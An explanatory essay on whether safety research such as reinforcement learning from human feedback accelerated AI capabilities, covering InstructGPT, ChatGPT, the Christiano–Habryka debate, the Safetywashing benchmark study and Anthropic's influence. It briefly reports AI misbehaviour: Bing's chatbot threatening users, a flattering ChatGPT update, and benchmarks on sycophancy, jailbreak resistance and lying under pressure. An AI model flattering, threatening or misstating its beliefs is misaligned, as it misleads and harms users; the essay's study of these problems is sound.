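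In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, showed that training AI with human feedback could work with a practical amount of human effort. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. Amodei then wanted a language model good enough to hold a real conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. This gave him a safety reason to help make OpenAI's language models bigger.

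In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with the method. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked the model's answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a supplied text, and wrote somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but they were no less biased.

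Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of safety research improving a product. GPT-3 already had much of the ability customers wanted, but it often continued a request instead of answering it. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, then trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method and released it in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

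#### The argument over ChatGPT

People disagree about how much of that success came from human feedback. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, debated the question in early 2023 in the discussion of Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of human feedback. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because it arrived when few people knew how good language models had become.

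OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference between them. Another participant found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than the earlier version. However, OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, as a sign that a chatbot trained only by imitation wouldn't sell. But he was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

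InstructGPT's results give both men some support. Training GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers clearly improved it, and adding the reward model improved it further.

They disagreed more about the money's effect than about its amount. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. These figures are plausible if the money had the same effect as other AI spending. If investment doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2–5% puts investment 1.5 to 4 weeks ahead of schedule. But Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as other AI spending, which by the same calculation gives one to four months.

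Christiano also argued that faster progress later would make up part of any delay. If developers wait while chips get cheaper, they can make a larger and more sudden jump when they start again. This argument is weaker if chip makers respond to demand, and they do. Buying more chips for AI in 2020 gave them a reason to build more factories, so starting early may have sped up later progress too.

#### Whether others would have found it

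Researchers were training programs with human feedback before safety advocates took up the idea. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were doing so in 2008, and other groups published methods for learning from comparisons in the years before Christiano's paper. Someone would therefore very likely have tried the method on language models eventually.

It is harder to show that they would have done so by 2022. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback two months before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, helped lead the project. A team with no such connection that was close to the same result would be much better evidence. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that if others would have done the work anyway, safety researchers can claim little credit for its benefits. Christiano replied that doing something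 sooner and in a different way still matters, but the same reasoning applies to the harm.

Human preferences now play a smaller part in training. Developers have replaced many human judgements with those of AI models that follow written principles, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Some developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Since 2024, much of the models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, for example by running a program's tests. Companies would have had a commercial reason to develop this last method even if nobody had worried about safety. Human feedback therefore probably contributed more to the boom of 2023 than to the abilities of today's best models.

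### Whether the methods made AI safer

A defender of human feedback can accept that it sped up AI capabilities and still say it was worth it, because companies adopted a method that makes models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. A fair test would compare the harm done by equally useful models, some trained with human feedback and some with the next best method. Nobody seems to have done this at scale. Human feedback can also teach models to flatter, because people like to be agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, after giving more weight to their approval in training.

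Ordinary safety tests can't settle the question either, because many of them mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

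| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
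| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company can raise its score on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also blame researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

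"Safetywashing" found that more capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests, whatever made them more capable. This doesn't show that safety research advances capabilities, although the study is sometimes cited as proof that it does. The correlations do weaken the defence of human feedback, since better scores for pleasing people are poor evidence of safety. Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had helped create ETHICS, one of the tests whose scores closely tracked general capabilities, which is a reason to trust the findings. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

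In 2025 Ren and colleagues followed their own advice and built MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty separately from knowledge. It compares the belief a model states when asked directly with its answer when pressured to say something else. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty.

#### How much research goes to safety

Christiano's case that safety research did little to speed up AI depends partly on how small the field is. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, counted roughly 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, about half of them on technical research. Both figures depend on what counts as safety. For example, training models with human feedback was a specialised safety topic in 2017, but by 2023 most chatbot developers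 were using it to improve their products.

Spending is harder to measure because the leading companies don't publish comparable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In 2024 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

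A small field usually has small side effects, but a single technique can have a much larger effect than the average. One method from a handful of safety researchers helped produce ChatGPT, while most other safety papers probably contributed nothing to any product.

### Influence on rivals and the law

Anthropic's main defence is that a careful company at the front of the field can change how others behave. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be safe. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI published a policy on danger thresholds three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In 2025 California passed a law that Anthropic had endorsed, requiring the largest developers to publish such policies.

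But the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its 2023 summit, and outside evaluators had been promoting the idea to several laboratories. Internal records could show whether rivals acted because of Anthropic. If a rival copied an expensive precaution and kept to it, that would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than if it only published a document. Anthropic has also pushed for both stricter and weaker laws. In 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to remove some of the enforcement powers from an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor later vetoed.

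Anthropic must also keep building to compete at the front. It reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on such self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

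Amodei accepts that there is a tension. Huamani reports that Amodei compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. Amodei said Anthropic had chosen to drive at perhaps 90 and spend the rest of its effort on safety. If he is right, the company is moving much more slowly than it could, but still faster than before.
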